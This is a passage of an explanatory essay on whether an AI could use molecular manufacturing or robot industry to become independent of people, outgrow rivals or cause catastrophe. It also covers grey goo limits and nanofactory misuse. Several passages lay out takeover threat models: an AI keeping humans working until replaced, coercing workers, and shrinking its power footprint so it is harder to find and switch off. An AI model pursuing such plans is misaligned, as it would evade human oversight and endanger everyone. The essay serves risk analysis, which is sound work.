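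An AI with a secure power supply would therefore have years to learn how to make chips. This would be hard, because the machines that print the most advanced chips all come from one Dutch company, ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers. But that supply chain is designed to produce huge numbers of chips cheaply. An AI that cared more about independence than cost might choose a simpler method, such as drawing each chip with a beam of electrons, which is far too slow for the mass market.

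An AI trying to keep going without people would have much better odds starting with a thousand good robots in a working factory than with one robot. Some people have suggested that a single robot with a roof of solar panels could get by on salvage, building a second robot from car parts, and so on. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and an empty world would be full of spare parts, but one robot can have an accident, and a robot that makes a cruder copy of itself out of scrap may get worse with each generation. The humanoids on sale in late 2026 can't do a labourer's job, so no AI could rely on them to take over from people now.

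The infrastructure argument is reassuring as long as AI depends on human workers. An AI that planned carefully and wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until it had replaced them. This reason would not restrain an AI that miscalculates or is indifferent to its own survival, and it weakens as people automate power stations and warehouses for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI might also pay or coerce some people to keep working, in which case it could take control well before it had enough robots to replace them.

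If molecular manufacturing worked, it would drastically shorten this dependence. One nanofactory that could make processors, motors, solar cells and more nanofactories would replace most of the supply chain. By Phoenix's figures, the first full-sized factory could follow the first fabricator within weeks, whereas conventional robots would need years to multiply.

The saving in power might matter even more than the saving in parts, because without molecular manufacturing, an AI that depends on large data centres is easy to find and switch off. An AI that runs on 100 megawatts, as a large data centre might, would need about two square kilometres of ordinary solar panels, at an average of 50 watts per square metre, and these would be visible from the air. By the figures Binder and Hall give, molecular computers could do the same computing on about a kilowatt, which 20 square metres of panels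 could supply. Hall's figures may be far too optimistic, but even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the AI would need only a megawatt and two hectares of panels, still small enough to pass for a farm's solar field.

### Outgrowing everyone else

An AI or a state might not need to attack anyone if its industry could grow fast enough. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes this kind of growth. Governments afraid of falling behind let AI systems openly build robot factories in special zones. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills humanity once the robots can run everything.

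The table shows how long such an industry would take to outproduce the rest of the world combined, assuming its doubling time stays constant and the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| Doubling time | Starting at 1% of world output | Starting at 25% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 19 months |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 week | 46 days | 11 days |
| 1 day | 6.6 days | 38 hours |

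Conventional industry belongs in the top row, at least at first. Rivals would have years to copy the methods, cut off supplies, negotiate or go to war. In the lower rows, they would have less time than it usually takes to agree on sanctions. Molecular manufacturing matters to this scenario mainly because a doubling time of days probably requires it or something equally new. Shortages of power and materials would slow the growth well before the end, as they would for any factory that doubled so quickly.

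On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world and reach military dominance. They suggested that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a technological lead of 30 years. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year takes 30 years to double, but a country with twice as many factories of the same kind isn't decades ahead of its neighbour technologically. The comparison works better if the extra output goes into research and new equipment, as it might if AI did the research.

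Nuclear weapons would also make it harder for a fast-growing power to dictate terms. A state with a tenth of its rival's output can still threaten to destroy the rival's cities, so the growing power would first need a way to stop the missiles. It would also have to survive the period when other states could see that they were about to lose and could still strike. An AI that grew inside a nuclear-armed state, with the government's approval, would be much better protected than one acting alone.

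Davidson and MacAskill also considered whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still expand its industry faster than its rivals. Such a state could clear land and override objections more easily than a democracy. It would need access to AI good enough to run the factories, though not necessarily the best.

### People with a nanofactory

If nanofactories existed, people could misuse them without help from a hostile AI. A government might mass-produce weapons in days, and a small group might make things that only governments can make now. Umbrello and Baum counted violence by rogue actors as one of the technology's clearest harms, but they also thought the technology could have military benefits by helping countries give up nuclear weapons. Overall, they tentatively expected more good than harm, largely because of the environmental benefits, but they had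 no numbers for these effects and drew no firm conclusion.

Misusing molecular manufacturing would require a working factory, a design for something harmful and a way around the controls. This would be impossible until someone had solved all the technical problems. The main thing to guard would then be the factory's design. Phoenix estimates that the complete instructions would probably fit on a laptop. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, but a thief with a copy of those instructions would need only one unrestricted factory to start making others.

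Manufacturers could build factories that accept only approved designs, much as some printers will not copy banknotes. This would stop casual misuse, but it would be less effective against a government that made its own factories, or a skilled engineer who could get one factory to build another without the restriction. AI matters here mainly as a designer. Without AI, a group that stole a factory would still need scarce experts to design a weapon. A capable AI with no safeguards could take their place.

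Umbrello and Baum note that early rules are easier to make because few careers and institutions depend on a young field. Early rules are also harder to get right, since nobody knows which designs will work. Molecular manufacturing is still at that early stage, with one company to regulate and a few dozen atoms placed so far.

### Runaway replicators

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario that became known as the grey goo problem. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to quantify it, using "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of an ecosystem.

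His worst case was a replicator of about 70 million atoms that copied itself in 100 seconds. In theory, it could convert all living matter in about two hours if energy, travel and heat were no obstacle. It would consume living things because they supply both carbon and fuel. Rock supplies almost no energy, so the planet itself is safe. A shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, because Drexler's designs contain much more of it than living tissue or soil does.

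Heat sets a stricter limit. Replicators give off waste heat as they build each kilogram of new machinery, and the Earth can shed this extra heat only by warming up and radiating more. Freitas assumed losses of 100 megajoules per kilogram, since a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be inefficient. He then calculated how long the last doubling would have to take to keep the Earth's surface below a given temperature.

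| Average warming | Losses of 1 MJ/kg | Losses of 10 MJ/kg | Losses of 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 6 days | 2 months | About 20 months |
| 19 °C | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

People usually quote the figure of 20 months. During that time the replicators would give off about 500 times as much heat as human civilisation does. Freitas treated a temperature rise of 4 °C as roughly the level at which climate monitoring would raise an immediate alarm. That threshold seems too high, because climatologists can measure changes of about a tenth of a degree in the global average temperature.

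Freitas's estimate of the amount of living matter now looks too high. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo put the carbon in all living things at about 550 billion tonnes, half of what he had assumed. Halving the amount to convert would halve each time in the table. But by his own rule the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

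Yudkowsky and Soares dispute these results in a footnote to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. They say Freitas gave his machines far too much shielding because he adopted Drexler's needlessly cautious assumption that a single radiation hit would disable a replicator. They think the true minimum could be three hours or thirty days, but almost certainly not three years.

The footnote's point is fair for one of his calculations, the one about replicators that float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. The shield makes up about 99 per cent of the volume of the smallest one he considered, and smaller machines would copy themselves faster. But the heat limit doesn't depend on the shield. Finishing in three hours without boiling the surface would require cutting energy losses to about half a megajoule per kilogram, nearly 200 times less than he assumed. At his figure, the replicators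 could finish in thirty days, with the surface close to boiling.

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Freitas's airborne machines could black out the sky in under three days while consuming the entire biosphere. Freitas did calculate that machines could black out the sky in two days. However, he calculated the consumption of living matter separately, for different machines, and that process is subject to the heat limit.

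The airborne case is nevertheless the weakest part of Freitas's argument. He concluded that every scenario allows early detection, but here complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours after a dimming of 1 per cent, which instruments would certainly notice. Earlier warning would depend on very sensitive dust monitors. He thought the machines would be very difficult to design, because they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

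Detection would help only if somebody could respond. The defences that Freitas describes are molecular machines, which people would have to build and deploy in advance. If only an AI had the technology, no such defences would exist, and the AI might not limit how hot the surface became. His limits are therefore most useful against an accident, or an attack by one group when others had the same technology. He recommended satellites to watch for unexplained heat, a long programme of defence research, and an immediate moratorium on experiments with foraging machines that copy themselves.

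An accident of this kind now looks unlikely for a simpler reason. Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that nobody who wanted useful products would build a free-living replicator. A nanofactory stays in one place, runs on prepared chemicals and takes instructions from outside. It can't move about, digest leaves or evolve by small mutations as bacteria do. It can still make another factory when someone tells it to, so fast growth doesn't require free-living replicators. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban such replicators, but they worried more about ordinary weapons made with the technology, since these would be easier to build and more attractive to buyers.

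This argument is convincing about accidents. A replicator able to live on whatever it found would be much harder to design than a factory, and a factory wouldn't turn into one because someone left it running. Freitas also thought such a replicator was highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. The argument has little bearing on a deliberate attempt to build one, which Phoenix and Drexler accepted would be possible, though very difficult.

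### Which should come first?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because if it went well, it could help people handle nanotechnology safely. In the opposite order, humanity would have to survive the dangers of nanotechnology and then those of superintelligence.

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 10 per cent chance. Facing both in turn gives a total risk of 14.5 per cent. If a safe superintelligence removed the danger from nanotechnology, the total would be 10 per cent.

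The order also affects the risk from AI itself. Molecular manufacturing would make computing very cheap, so AI developers could get further by brute force, with less understanding of what they were building. Drexler based his 1992 estimate of a molecular computer's power use on sliding diamond rods because they were easy to analyse. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, he and Merkle calculated in 1996 that another design could release 10,000 times less heat per operation, though with less cautious assumptions. If cheap computing hurried people into building superintelligence and doubled its risk to 20 per cent, the total risk in the example would rise from 14.5 to 24 per cent. Umbrello and Baum also count the effect on AI among the harms of molecular manufacturing.

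Bostrom's case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on the superintelligence being safe. A hostile one might invent molecular manufacturing and use it, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Bostrom's argument also gives no reason to hurry, because time spent making superintelligence safer reduces the larger of the two risks, as long as nanotechnology doesn't arrive in the meantime.

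There is little sign at present that molecular manufacturing will speed up AI development. AI systems now do much of the work of software engineers, while mechanosynthesis has produced chains of four carbon atoms. The order Drexler expected in 1986, with assemblers coming first and building the fast AI, now looks less likely than the reverse. Atomically precise methods could still have a more modest effect by improving computer chips long before anyone can build a nanofactory.

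### What recent risk assessments cover

The best-known recent assessments of AI risk barely discuss molecular manufacturing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none on molecular manufacturing. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. It concludes that extinction by any of these routes would be extremely hard to bring about but impossible to rule out. It also concludes that the AI would have to be able to keep going without human maintainers, which is the infrastructure argument described earlier.

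Studies that focus on dangers with some evidence behind them can reasonably leave the technology out. Because both documents omit it, neither is evidence for or against Yudkowsky's scenario.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests making such arguments more productive by defining a particular technology, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long that AI would need. The exchange between Kokotajlo and titotal came close to this, but Kokotajlo estimated the time for superintelligences with a nation's help, while titotal estimated it for an AI working in secret.
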